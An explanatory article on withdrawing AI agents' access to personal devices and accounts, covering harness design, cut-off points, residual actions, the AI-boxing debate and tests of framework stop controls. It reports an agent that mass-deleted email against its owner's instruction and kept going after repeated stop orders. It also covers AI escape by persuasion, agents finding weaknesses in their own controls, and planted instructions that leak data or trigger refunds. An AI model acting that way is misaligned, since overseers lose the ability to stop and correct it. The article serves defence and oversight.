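# Cutting an AI off from personal devices as a way to contain it

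## What does it mean to cut an AI off from personal devices?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. Many people now run agents on their own computers and phones, where they can read mail, start programs and use accounts. Cutting an agent off from personal devices means withdrawing that access, temporarily or permanently, without deleting the underlying model. A personal device here means a person's phone, computer or home appliance, together with the accounts signed in on it. The definition includes accounts because an agent that loses access to a laptop but keeps the password to the owner's mailbox can still read and send the owner's mail.

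A cut-off works from outside the agent. Telling the agent to keep away from the mailbox is only an instruction, which the agent might not follow.

### Model, harness and agent

The models in question are large language models (LLMs), which take in text and return text. On its own, an LLM cannot open a file or send an email. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is an ordinary program with a fixed set of inputs, such as one that writes a file, queries a calendar or runs a command on the computer. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop and supplies memory, tools and permissions. In USA Today in September 2026, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compared the model to an actor and the harness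 to the stage and script.

Pirch and colleagues illustrate the loop with a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness sends the model the request as text, along with the chat history, any stored information about the user (such as where they live) and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a structured answer that names a tool, here the weather service, and its inputs. The harness runs that tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which then names the spreadsheet tool. This continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its step limit, and then the harness sends the user a reply.

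The model acts on the computer only through the harness, so somebody can cut off the agent's access to the computer without changing the model.

The best-known agent of this kind is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that dates from November 2025. By May 2026, on the count of Pirch and colleagues, it had more than 360,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, which made it the sixth most-starred project there. (A star is roughly a bookmark, so the figure measures interest better than use.) Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, describes it as an agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes the initiative without waiting for a prompt. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, divide it into five parts:

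- the gateway, which receives messages and controls who may talk to the agent
- the runtime, which runs the loop
- the tools
- the skills, which are mostly written descriptions of how to do some job with the tools
- the stored sessions, a saved record of earlier conversations and tasks

OpenClaw can read whatever its user connects to it, which can include local files, email, calendars, web pages, and chats on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and several other services. Jin and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of recent conversations and a to-do list. OpenClaw reads the messages, identifies what needs action, and can then schedule the meetings and send the follow-up messages itself. Pirch and colleagues mention people who let such agents control smart home devices and trade stocks. To do these things, the agent needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens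 that let software act on an account or service. One key lets the harness use a model, and others give access to the user's accounts.

Either a message from the user or a timer can start the loop. OpenClaw supports scheduled jobs and a "heartbeat", a regular signal that wakes the agent to check whether there is anything to do. An agent may therefore be working in a user's mailbox while the user is asleep, so a user who plans to cut it off only after noticing something wrong may not be awake to notice.

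Users instruct OpenClaw in plain language, through chat and a set of text files. After installation, in a step called hatching, the user answers questions about the agent's name, its style of reply and how it should address its owner. The harness then adds text about the tools and the expected behaviour, usually with some security guidance. Pirch and colleagues point out that these files guide the model but don't enforce anything. The model processes them with the rest of the conversation, and later text can override them. Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, had told her OpenClaw to confirm before acting, but it still began to mass-delete her email. A control that works regardless of how the model interprets its instructions has to be built into the harness, the device or the account.

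### Three arrangements

How much an agent loses with a given phone or laptop depends on where the agent runs and what the device does for it.

In the simplest arrangement, the harness runs on the device. The model often runs in a company's data centre, which the harness reaches over the internet. Cutting this agent off from the device removes its access to the files, programs, command line and browser, including any website where the browser is already signed in. Taking away the whole device also stops the harness, which is nearly the same as stopping the agent. A narrower cut-off leaves the harness running and blocks its access to only some folders or accounts. Careful users set up this kind of boundary in advance by running the harness inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. James Wilson, technology editor of the security show *Risky Business*, complained to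 Krebs on Security that far too many people install OpenClaw on a personal device without any such boundary.

The harness can also run on a remote server and operate the device from there. OpenClaw supports this through nodes, which its documentation page *Nodes* defines as companion devices that connect to the gateway and make a set of commands available to it. A phone, a Mac or an Apple Watch can be a node. The commands cover such things as the camera, notifications and system functions, and on a Mac they extend to the screen and control of the computer itself. A cut-off here breaks the link between server and device, so the agent can no longer take a picture with the phone or run a command on the Mac. It keeps its memory, its own server and every account whose credential is stored on that server, so a full cut-off has to deal with the accounts separately.

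In the third arrangement, the device only supplies data or carries messages. Texting an OpenClaw agent from WhatsApp does not give it control of the phone. According to the documentation, these messages arrive at the gateway, not at a node, and the phone does about what it would do if the user were texting a friend. Other devices may pass on photographs, a location or a temperature reading. Cutting off the device removes the agent's source of information or its line to the user, but the agent can still act elsewhere. This may even make matters worse, because the user loses the channel for giving the agent orders.

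One household can easily have all three. Suppose the gateway runs on a desktop computer at home, the owner's phone is a node, and the owner talks to the agent through WhatsApp on the same phone. If the owner removes the phone as a node, the agent loses access to its camera. The WhatsApp conversation still works because it never went through the node, and the agent can still send email because the mailbox credential is on the desktop. The owner could truthfully say they had cut the agent off from the phone, even though the agent would keep most of its power.

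### Shutdown, deletion and refusal

Politicians and journalists more often speak of a "kill switch". USA Today uses the phrase for measures ranging from isolating an agent, so that it cannot reach certain systems, to cutting the power to a model's servers. Isolating an agent in this way is a cut-off, while cutting the power is a shutdown, which stops the agent or the model itself.

A company could shut down one model and leave an agent's access to somebody's laptop intact, as long as the harness has another model to call. Nguyen told USA Today that if his harness loses its connection to OpenAI, he can switch it to Anthropic, and after that to Amazon, Google or a Chinese company. Cutting the agent off leaves every model running, but it works whichever model the harness calls next, because the harness no longer has the credential or the connection. By Nguyen's estimate, a harness takes only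 20 to 30 lines of code. He says it can exist anywhere on the internet, often across several computers, so only shutting down the whole internet would be sure to stop an agent. The estimate is plausible for a bare loop, which Pirch and colleagues set out in sixteen lines, though OpenClaw, with its gateway and many channels, is much bigger. Nguyen is talking about stopping an agent everywhere, whereas the owner of one laptop and one mailbox has a smaller problem and can do something about it without an AI company's help.

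Deleting a model goes further than shutting it down, because it erases the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. All of the model's users lose access to it, as do researchers who wanted to find out why it misbehaved. A person who uses a hosted model through OpenClaw cannot delete it and rarely has a reason to want to.

Cutting an agent off, even early, differs from never granting it access, because of what the agent may have stored and done in the meantime. OpenClaw keeps transcripts and other stored state from one session to the next, and Jin and colleagues warn that sensitive information can remain there after the conversation in which it came up. An agent that loses access to an inbox after a month may still have much of the inbox in its records. It may also have sent messages, changed files and set up jobs to run later. Never granting access avoids all this, but the owner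 then gets no use from the agent and learns nothing about how it behaves with access.

### Two senses of "reversible"

People who prefer cutting an agent off to more drastic measures often call it reversible, but this can easily overstate what a cut-off achieves, because the word has two senses. In the first sense, a cut-off is reversible if somebody can restore the access afterwards, for example by reconnecting the owner's phone or issuing a new credential for the mailbox. In the second sense, an event is reversible if somebody can undo its effects. A cut-off can be reversible in the first sense without helping anyone undo the effects of an event.

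Suppose the agent that turns conversations into a to-do list and acts on it puts a meeting in the calendar and emails a client to confirm a price. Five minutes later, the owner notices that the price is wrong and withdraws the agent's access to both accounts. The next day, after the fault is corrected, the owner restores access. The cut-off was fully reversible, and so was the calendar entry, since the owner could delete it. But the email had reached the client before the owner noticed the error, and changing the agent's access could not undo that. The email is a committed effect, an action that the agent's own system can no longer recall. From here on, "reversible" means only that the agent's access can be restored.

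Even a cut-off that somebody can lift in a minute may do some lasting damage, because the agent can't act while it has no access. For example, if the agent would have paid a bill on the afternoon of the cut-off, the payment will be late even if somebody restores access the next morning.

### The older idea of a box

Long before anyone had such an agent on a laptop, writers on AI discussed a more drastic form of isolation called boxing. A very capable AI would be kept on sealed hardware and could affect the outside world only through a narrow channel. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy, 2012) traces the idea to Eric Drexler, who suggested in 1986 that people confine machines with superhuman abilities so that they could study and use the machines' output safely.

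Much of the debate was about whether a confined AI could escape. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He argued that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" whose side effect was release. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, tested a similar scenario in role-play. He played the AI, another person played the gatekeeper, and they could only chat by text. He persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five games. Five games between humans are too few to estimate how often an AI would escape, but they suggest that a text channel is enough for an escape by persuasion. Yampolskiy is more favourable to confinement. He compares it to prisons, which make society safer even though some inmates have escaped from maximum-security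 ones. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) has a similarly modest aim, a confinement protocol that might delay harm while people continue to benefit from the system.

The other objection was that a box makes the AI less useful. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yampolskiy quotes, called a box from which no information escapes "impossible, or at least pointless", since nobody outside could interact with the system or even observe it. Some information has to come out, and how much depends on the system's job. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examine an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. A box limits such a system comparatively little, because its work consists of text that people read, though the three still find considerable difficulties in controlling it. OpenClaw's job is to act, which a box would prevent.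 Krebs on Security observes that it is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life.

Withdrawing device access is a milder measure than boxing, and it happens after the agent has already been given access. The same objection applies, because containing an agent also limits what it can do for its owner. An agent needs much of the same access to organize a mailbox as it would to delete one, so an owner who withdraws that access to prevent deletion also loses the agent's help with organizing.

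Containment can also make it harder to gather evidence. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) discusses the box as a place for testing, because developers should test a highly capable AI before they use it and the test itself may be dangerous. The AI might, for instance, copy itself to the internet. Isolation there lets developers gather evidence safely, but on a personal device it can leave both the agent and its owner with less evidence. Suppose an agent finds a strange payment request in its owner's email, and the owner, alarmed at what the agent is doing, closes the mailbox to it. The agent can no longer look up the earlier correspondence that would show whether the request is genuine. The owner will not see what the agent would have done with the request, and so has less to go on in deciding whether the alarm was justified.

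## How can access be withdrawn?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the Meta safety director whose OpenClaw agent began deleting her email, tried to stop it by messaging it from her phone. According to the exchange reproduced on Willison's weblog, she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. to describe what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". In a post quoted in PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini*, Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini, the desktop computer that hosted the agent, "like I was defusing a bomb". She stopped the agent there by shutting down the programs that ran it.

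It is unclear how much mail Yue lost. She described the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue had told the agent to look through the inbox and suggest messages to archive or delete, but to take no action until she approved. The instruction had worked on what she called her toy inbox. Her real inbox was far bigger, and she believes its size triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Compaction is needed because a model can take in only so much text at once, and the harness resends the conversation at every step, so a long job eventually reaches the limit. Yue says her instruction got lost in the summary. Dataconomy describes the same sequence, but the diagnosis is Yue's own.

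Compaction could plausibly explain why the agent started deleting, but it doesn't readily explain why the agent continued after three new orders to stop. Those orders were the most recent messages, and a summary replaces the oldest ones first. The harness may have held the orders back until the current run of commands had finished, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. It is unclear from Yue's account which happened.

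### Asking and enforcing

In both cases Yue was asking the agent to stop, which works only if the model's next answer contains no further command. Yue enforced the stop by killing the processes, which left nothing running on the Mac mini to carry out the model's commands.

A message telling an agent to stop can be a request to the model or a command that the harness enforces. A developer could build a harness that checks every incoming message for the word "stop" and ends the loop before the model sees the message. A text from the user's phone would then be enough to stop the agent. The chat window doesn't show which kind of harness is running, so it is worth finding out before giving the agent a real inbox.

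The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly advises organisations to put their own controls around AI agents. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, a summary for small businesses, reports the NCSC's warning that the safeguards inside a model "can be bypassed" and are not enough by themselves where the risk is higher. The NCSC published this interim guidance on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things that nobody had sanctioned or intended, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

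### One assistant, seven places to cut

In *The Law of Stop*, Oren Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, describes a range of stops. The simplest kind is the red button on an escalator, which anyone can press to stop the whole machine. Agents are at the far end of the range because many parties share control of an agent, and stopping it at one point may leave it running at another. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each site where somebody could halt it.

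There are roughly seven places to cut off the access of an agent on a personal device: the instruction, the process, the operating system's permissions, the credentials, the network, the link to the model, and the hardware with its power supply. They differ in who controls them, how quickly a cut takes effect, and what it doesn't affect.

Suppose an assistant runs on a laptop and uses a model in a company's data centre. It has three powers:

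- It reads and sends the owner's mail with a token that the mail company issued.
- It changes the owner's calendar through the laptop's own calendar program, which the owner has allowed it to use.
- It unlocks the front door through a hub, a small box on the home Wi-Fi that passes commands to the lock. The hub accepts the assistant's commands because the assistant has a key for it.

One evening the owner notices that the assistant is sending strange replies to old emails.

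The owner will probably first think of typing "stop", as Yue did. Anyone with access to the chat can do this from anywhere, and if it works, the assistant stops within seconds. But the assistant still has access to the mailbox token, the calendar and the door key, and the next message or scheduled job can start it again.

### The process

The operating system (Windows, macOS, Android and so on) controls which programs run. To end the harness, the owner selects it in Task Manager on Windows or Activity Monitor on a Mac and quits it. A Mac offers an ordinary quit and a force quit. An ordinary quit sends the program a request to close, which gives it time to save its work, but the program may keep running. With a force quit, the operating system stops the program and takes back its memory, whatever the program was doing. Either takes a second or two for somebody at the keyboard. Yue's difficulty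 was getting to the keyboard, but a user who sets up remote login in advance can end a process from another room or city.

Programs that the harness has started, such as a script that moves files, may keep running after the harness is killed. Many background programs also register with the operating system as services, so that it restarts them if they crash. If the harness is registered this way, the operating system may treat the kill as a crash and restart it a few seconds later, which brings the agent back. The owner should therefore switch off the service first and then end whatever is still running.

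On the laptop, this stops the strange replies and any new commands to the calendar and the door. But the token and the hub key remain on the disk, and the calendar permission remains in the settings. If anyone restarts the harness, the assistant regains all three powers.

### The operating system's permissions

Phones separate apps from one another by default. An app needs the user's permission to use the camera, microphone, contacts, calendar or location, and the user can withdraw each permission later. The controls are under Privacy & Security in an iPhone's settings and in the permission manager on Android. They let the owner of a phone that serves as an OpenClaw node limit fairly precisely what the server can do with it. If the owner turns off the OpenClaw app's camera permission, the server can still send the command to take a picture, but the phone won't carry it out.

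Computers are more permissive, because desktop programs have traditionally had nearly all the powers of the person who started them. macOS now has switches for some of those powers, including access to protected folders or the whole disk, recording the screen, and controlling the computer (listed under "Accessibility"). Windows has switches for the camera, microphone and location, but has long used a single switch for all traditional desktop programs. On either system, the owner can set a firmer boundary by running the harness under a separate user account, which normally can't open the owner's private files.

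These switches apply to programs, and the agent may not be listed under its own name. A harness started from the Mac's Terminal program, for example, often runs under Terminal's permissions. Withdrawing a permission from Terminal restricts the agent, but also everything else the owner runs from Terminal. Some changes take effect only after the program restarts.

In the laptop example, the owner can withdraw access to the calendar program in a few seconds. The strange replies continue, because the harness sends them straight to the mail company's servers, which doesn't require the calendar permission. The assistant can also still change appointments if it can use the laptop's browser and the browser is signed in to the same calendar account.

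### Credentials

To cut off the mailbox itself, the owner has to go through the mail company. When the owner first connected the assistant, the company asked whether the assistant could read and send mail. After the owner agreed, the company issued two tokens, as is common for this kind of connection. The harness sends the access token with every request. That token typically lasts about an hour, and when it expires, the harness uses the refresh token, which lasts much longer, to get a new one.

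To revoke the connection, the owner signs in to the mail account on any device, finds the assistant in the list of connected apps and removes it. The mail company then rejects the refresh token. It may also reject the access token immediately, but some services accept access tokens until they expire, so the assistant could keep sending mail for up to an hour. Yue might have been able to revoke access this way from her phone, if her agent was using this kind of token.

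Deleting the token from the laptop is a weaker measure, since any copy elsewhere still works. Changing the account password may not help either, because only some services cancel existing tokens when the password changes.

The owner can also replace the token with a narrower one that allows the assistant to read mail but not to send or delete it. This partial restriction would stop the replies, but it would not make the assistant harmless. Heaton explains that if an agent can see private information, read outside material and connect to the internet, hidden instructions in a web page or document could lead it to put some of the private data into the next web address it visits. Whoever runs that website would receive the data, and the agent would not need write permission to send it. Opening some links can also confirm an order or start a password reset.

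A credential is easiest to revoke when nobody else uses it. Heaton reports that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own account, with permissions limited to the current task. An administrator can then see in the log which agent did something and switch off that agent alone. The laptop's owner has only partly done this. Only the assistant uses the mailbox token, but the calendar program uses the owner's own sign-in, so cancelling that sign-in would disconnect the owner as well. Whether the assistant's access to the door can be cancelled separately depends on how the household set up the hub. If the assistant has its own key, the owner can delete it in the hub's app. If every phone in the family uses the same key, replacing it means everyone has to reconnect their phone before it can open the door again.

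The NCSC also prefers credentials that expire quickly. These are especially useful for agents that work at night, because the agent loses access even if no one is awake to notice a problem. However, an agent with a refresh token can renew its credential by itself. An owner who wants the agent's access to a mailbox to end at midnight needs to withhold the refresh token too, and then has to approve the connection again each day.

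The service an agent connects to can also withdraw access without the owner. Perez recounts that in July 2026 the AI hosting company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The NCSC asks organisations to make their agents' traffic as easy as possible for outsiders to recognise, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. A service that recognises the traffic can block that one agent and tell its owner, instead of having to guess where the traffic came from.

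### The network

Revoking credentials means knowing what they all are. A network cut needs no such list. A firewall compares each connection with a set of rules and blocks the ones that the rules don't allow. Heaton sets out the NCSC's four levels of network access, which apply to an agent's ordinary working conditions as much as to an emergency:

| Level | What the agent can reach | What this means for the laptop assistant |
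|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | It can use the mailbox and any website |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | It can use the mailbox and the model, if both are on the list |
| 3 | Only the model's own service | It can work on local files but cannot send mail |
| 4 | Nothing outside | It works only if the model runs inside the sandbox |

A sandbox is a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach. The NCSC recommends blocking everything by default and allowing only what the task requires. Heaton says level 2 closes the leak through web addresses, since the agent can't visit an attacker's website that isn't on the allowed list. But the laptop assistant needs its email provider on that list, and as long as it can send mail, it can send private data by email. Combining level 2 with a read-only mailbox token would close both routes.

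If the firewall is on the laptop and the agent has administrator rights there, the agent may be able to change the firewall's rules. Heaton reports the NCSC's warning that agents can discover weaknesses in their own controls, and that one layer of sandboxing is therefore not enough for high-stakes work. A rule on the home router is harder for the agent to change, unless the router's password is in a file on the laptop or in an old email.

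In an emergency, the owner can turn off the laptop's Wi-Fi, which cuts the assistant off from the mailbox, the hub and the model at once. If the owner blocks the laptop's internet access at the router, the laptop can still reach the hub, because that connection never leaves the house. The assistant can't get new decisions from its model, but a script it wrote earlier could still unlock the door. Neither cut affects the files on the laptop. The calendar program also keeps its own copy of the calendar, so an appointment change the assistant made just before the cut may reach the owner's other devices when the connection returns.

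### The link to the model

The assistant needs an answer from the model before each new step. The owner can stop these answers by deleting the key the harness uses to call the model, which usually takes a minute on the model company's website. At the next step, the harness receives an error instead of a command, so the loop has nothing to carry out. The mailbox token, calendar permission and hub key remain valid, though.

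Cutting a single assistant off from its model has little advantage over killing its process, except that the owner can do it from a phone. It is more useful to an organisation that runs hundreds of agents on different machines and sends all their requests through one connection, because cutting that connection can halt them all. According to a Gulf News opinion piece on kill switches, the NCSC advises that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and interrupt the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, as well as stop the agents' processes.

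Because a harness can switch models, an owner who has stored keys for three model companies has to delete all three.

The model company can also cut the link, but this may be slower and may affect many more people. Gulf News reports that under OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts, the company should pause the activity unless its responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. That is quick for staff who have to investigate, but the messages in Yue's exchange span three minutes. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company had no way to separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the owners of well-behaved assistants.

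### Hardware and power

Turning the laptop off stops everything that runs on it, and anyone in the room can do it without a password. Unplugging would have turned off Yue's Mac mini, but a laptop keeps running on its battery. Closing the lid usually puts a laptop to sleep, but some laptops wake from sleep for background tasks. Holding down the power button for several seconds forces most laptops off. The owner may then lose unsaved work and the contents of memory, which might have shown what the assistant was doing.

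If the harness is registered as a service, it may start again when the laptop does. An owner who turns the laptop back on to see what went wrong could restart the strange replies before opening any files, so it is safer to disconnect the home router first.

Cutting the laptop's power does not affect the other machines. The mail company still accepts the token from any computer that has a copy. The hub and the lock have their own power, and the hub still accepts the digital key. The owner can also take the batteries out of the lock and use an ordinary metal key, and then no command from any computer will open the door.

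### What to cut first

The NCSC's central demand for emergencies is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug", as Professional Security puts it, and halt its agents as soon as it detects an incident or somebody reports one. Heaton adds that the NCSC wants a named person in charge of agent activity, along with logs and monitoring. The agency had warned in May that problems are harder to notice when agents act faster than people can check their work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

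The NCSC wrote this for organisations, but a household can use most of it. The best order depends on where the owner is. If the owner is at the laptop, turning off the Wi-Fi comes first because it takes one click and stops outgoing mail and any commands to the hub. Before reconnecting anything, the owner should switch off the harness's service and end its processes, because a harness that is still running may try again when the connection returns. The owner can then use a phone to remove the assistant from the mail account and delete its hub key.

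An owner who is away from home should start with the mail account, because the harm is happening there and they can revoke its token from a phone. They should revoke the hub key and the model key next. Cutting off calendar access has to wait until the owner is back at the laptop, unless they have set up remote access, but without a model the assistant can't decide on new changes to the calendar.

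Either sequence takes a few minutes for someone who knows where all the settings are, but finding them for the first time while an agent deletes mail would take much longer. An owner who tried the whole sequence once beforehand would learn whether the harness restarts itself and whether the list of connected apps is complete.

### Products sold as kill switches

Businesses with many agents can't do this by hand, and companies including CrowdStrike, Okta and Nvidia offer products to do it for them, often called "kill switches." Products with that label can cut access at different points. Okta mainly manages how people and software sign in, so it is well placed to revoke credentials. CrowdStrike's software runs on the computers it protects, where it can stop a process or isolate the machine from the network. Nvidia supplies software for running agents, where a control can restrict what the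 harness does. Each approach can miss access that is controlled elsewhere. Revoking every sign-in that Okta manages, for example, would not disable a key that an employee had pasted into a file on a laptop.

A vendor's description of such a product shows what the engineers intended, but a buyer needs to know what happens when an agent is stopped halfway through a job. Independent testers could measure the time between the order to stop and the agent's last action, count the credentials that still work afterwards, and check whether anything restarts. They should repeat the test with an agent that is trying to continue, because tests have already found that stop controls can let some actions through. Gulf News similarly argues that companies should prove what they can stop and identify what may continue.

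There are some signs of a market for such tests. Professional Security reports that CREST, a non-profit that accredits security firms, has launched a standard for companies that test AI systems. The standard covers security testing of LLM-based systems in general, so a certificate under it would not by itself show that anybody had tried the kill switch.

Until there are results of that kind, buyers have to question the seller. Heaton suggests asking which of the four network levels the agent runs at, whose identity it uses, whether it can have its own identity, what it logs and how to turn it off. Harshil Parikh, a vice president at the security company Checkmarx, which has its own products to sell, told Professional Security that "someone has to be able to stop it immediately, without a meeting". A buyer can test this during a sales demonstration by asking the vendor to start an agent on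 a long job, then telling the vendor to stop it partway through.

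## What can continue after the cut-off?

Suppose the owner of the laptop assistant has stopped the harness, removed the assistant from the mail account and deleted its key to the front door. No part of the assistant is still running on the laptop, but its task may continue, because an agent can hand work to other machines that don't need the laptop.

Any power to act that survives a cut-off is residual authority. The assistant could have left some behind in several ways that afternoon:

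- It wrote a price quote to a client and told the mail company to send it at eight the next morning. The message is now in a queue on the mail company's servers.
- It opened an account with a booking site, which issued it a token. Removing the assistant from the mail account doesn't cancel that token, because a different company issued it.
- It set the laptop's scheduler to run a script every night that moves old files to an online folder. The script needs neither the harness nor the model.
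- It asked a sub-agent, a second agent that takes on part of a job, to find a plumber and book a visit. The sub-agent runs on another server with its own harness and credentials.

The owner can deal with each of these, but has to find it first. The harness's saved record of commands is probably the best place to look, which is a good reason not to wipe the laptop before checking that record.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that what revoking access can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed. The owner can delete the waiting quote until eight o'clock. Once the mail company hands it over for delivery, it is a committed effect, and changing the assistant's access will not bring it back.

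Sometimes the owner can't tell whether an action went through. If the assistant was buying a printer when the connection dropped, the shop may or may not have completed the order, and placing it again could buy a second printer. Sub-agents add to this problem, because two agents that are each allowed to buy one printer can buy two without either exceeding its limit.

### Frameworks that don't fully stop

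Work can also continue inside the harness itself after a stop. Many developers build their harness on a framework, a software library that provides the loop and controls for pausing, cancelling and setting time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests those controls in six open-source frameworks. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, and others still need to check its results, but the tests are available for review and run without a paid model.

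Khan sets out four guarantees that a person using these controls would expect:

- While the agent waits for approval, no action that the approval is meant to control takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never happens.
- When the agent resumes, each action happens at most once.
- After the software reports a cancellation or a timeout, no further action takes effect.

No framework formally promises all this, but the names of the controls and the documentation imply it. Khan therefore calls the failures a mismatch between what operators assume and what they get, and leaves open whether each one is a bug.

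The framework tests use ordinary code instead of an AI model to simulate the agent and its tools, so every run goes the same way and only the framework is tested. Each simulated action writes a line to a log at the point where a real tool could no longer undo the action. A line that appears during a pause or after a cancellation counts as a failure. Khan set these criteria in advance and got the same verdicts in at least three separate computing environments.

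| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout only after the action |

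Pausing one action may not stop others that the agent started in the same step. For example, an assistant might ask for approval to pay an invoice and, in the same step, email the supplier that the money is on its way. The framework pauses only the payment, so the email goes out even if the owner rejects the payment. Answering faster would not help, because in every failing test the parallel action had finished before the framework let anyone answer.

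An approval does hold back whatever comes after it on the same path. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps. A developer who puts an approval directly before each risky action should avoid most of the problem, although LangGraph has had bugs when several approvals were pending at once.

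LangGraph repeats actions because both versions resume by running the interrupted step again from its beginning. A step that charges a card and then asks for approval will charge the card twice. LangGraph's documentation mentions this. The three frameworks that passed keep a record of finished work and continue from there.

Cancellation fails for some tools in all six frameworks. In the Python frameworks, it fails when a tool runs on its own thread, a separate line of work within the program. The framework reports that the run is over, but the tool finishes anyway. Tools written so that Python can interrupt them stopped properly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. LangGraph.js failed even with tools of that kind, because JavaScript cannot interrupt an operation that is already pending.

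Timeouts fail in much the same way. The OpenAI Agents SDK sensibly doesn't allow a time limit on a tool that it can't interrupt. CrewAI keeps the user waiting past the deadline until the action finishes, then reports the timeout.

Khan considers the pause failure the most serious and ranks cancellation and timeout failures lower, because each lets through only an action already under way. That ranking may not suit someone trying to cut an agent off. They are more likely to be cancelling a run than rejecting a request, and the one action that gets through could be a bank transfer. Force-quitting the whole harness also ends its threads, so it stops the agent more dependably than the framework's cancel command, although a request that has already left the laptop will still arrive.

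### How often actions slip through

To test whether real models would trigger the pause failure, Khan chose three tasks especially likely to trigger it and ran each 100 times on LangGraph with each of four models. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and DeepSeek's model for none. GPT-4o produced similar numbers on two other frameworks, so LangGraph's design is not the sole cause.

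In these runs, the workflow had the approval on one branch and the risky action on a parallel one. The action went ahead every time a model requested it in the same step as something else, which was almost certain given the earlier tests. How often models make such combined requests is uncertain.

On ordinary tasks, models mostly don't request an action that needs approval in the same turn as a harmless lookup. Khan looked at 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In 71 of them the model requested an action that would need approval, and it never requested a lookup alongside it. The models tended to look up several things at once and then act one step at a time. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential changes together in 9 of its 52 turns that included an action needing approval, but Claude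 never did.

This caution may depend more on the task than on the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as releasing software and telling the team about it, the model requested both steps at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are not rare, since 45 of τ-bench's 115 shop tasks need at least two consequential changes.

An attacker can also cause the combination. When a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund, GPT-4o requested the refund alongside some lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude and none for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

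GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. The framework failures don't depend on the model, but later framework releases may fix them.

There is less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. Khan found thirteen public reports of such failures. Six concern repeated actions and two concern cancellation. The other five describe faults in handling parallel approvals, but none describes an action taking effect while its owner was deciding. However, a user might never notice if this happened, or might blame the tool.

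### A gate outside the agent

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that every tool must call before it acts. The tool submits the action with a label for its run. SoundGate blocks the action if somebody has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if the same action has already gone through. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a person decides. Otherwise, SoundGate allows it.

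SoundGate deals with leftover threads without having to stop them. A thread that survives a cancellation can keep computing, but if it tries to send an email, SoundGate blocks it. With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs.

SoundGate adds little delay. One check took about 53 microseconds. In a trial on 20 τ-bench conversations, it added about 1.1 milliseconds to each change, while a typical conversation lasted more than half a minute. It let through all 20 legitimate changes. SoundGate can also save each decision to disk before answering, so that a crash doesn't erase it. A check then takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a person may need a minute to approve something.

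All of this depends on every action passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, that tool can act unchecked and nobody gets a warning. To prevent this on Linux, Khan has the operating system block the tools' network connections to everything except the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of bypassing it. Other Linux controls restrict what tools can write to files. Khan hasn't built equivalents for other operating systems, so on a Mac or a Windows laptop the guarantee depends mainly on the developer remembering to connect every tool.

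A personal assistant makes the condition harder to meet, because a single command-line tool can delete files, send data or start other programs. Somebody has to decide which of the tool's commands need checking.

In this design, tools must refuse to act when they can't reach the gate, so switching the gate off blocks every action that depends on it. Switching it off can't recall actions the gate has already released.

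### Stopped, not stopped, or cannot tell

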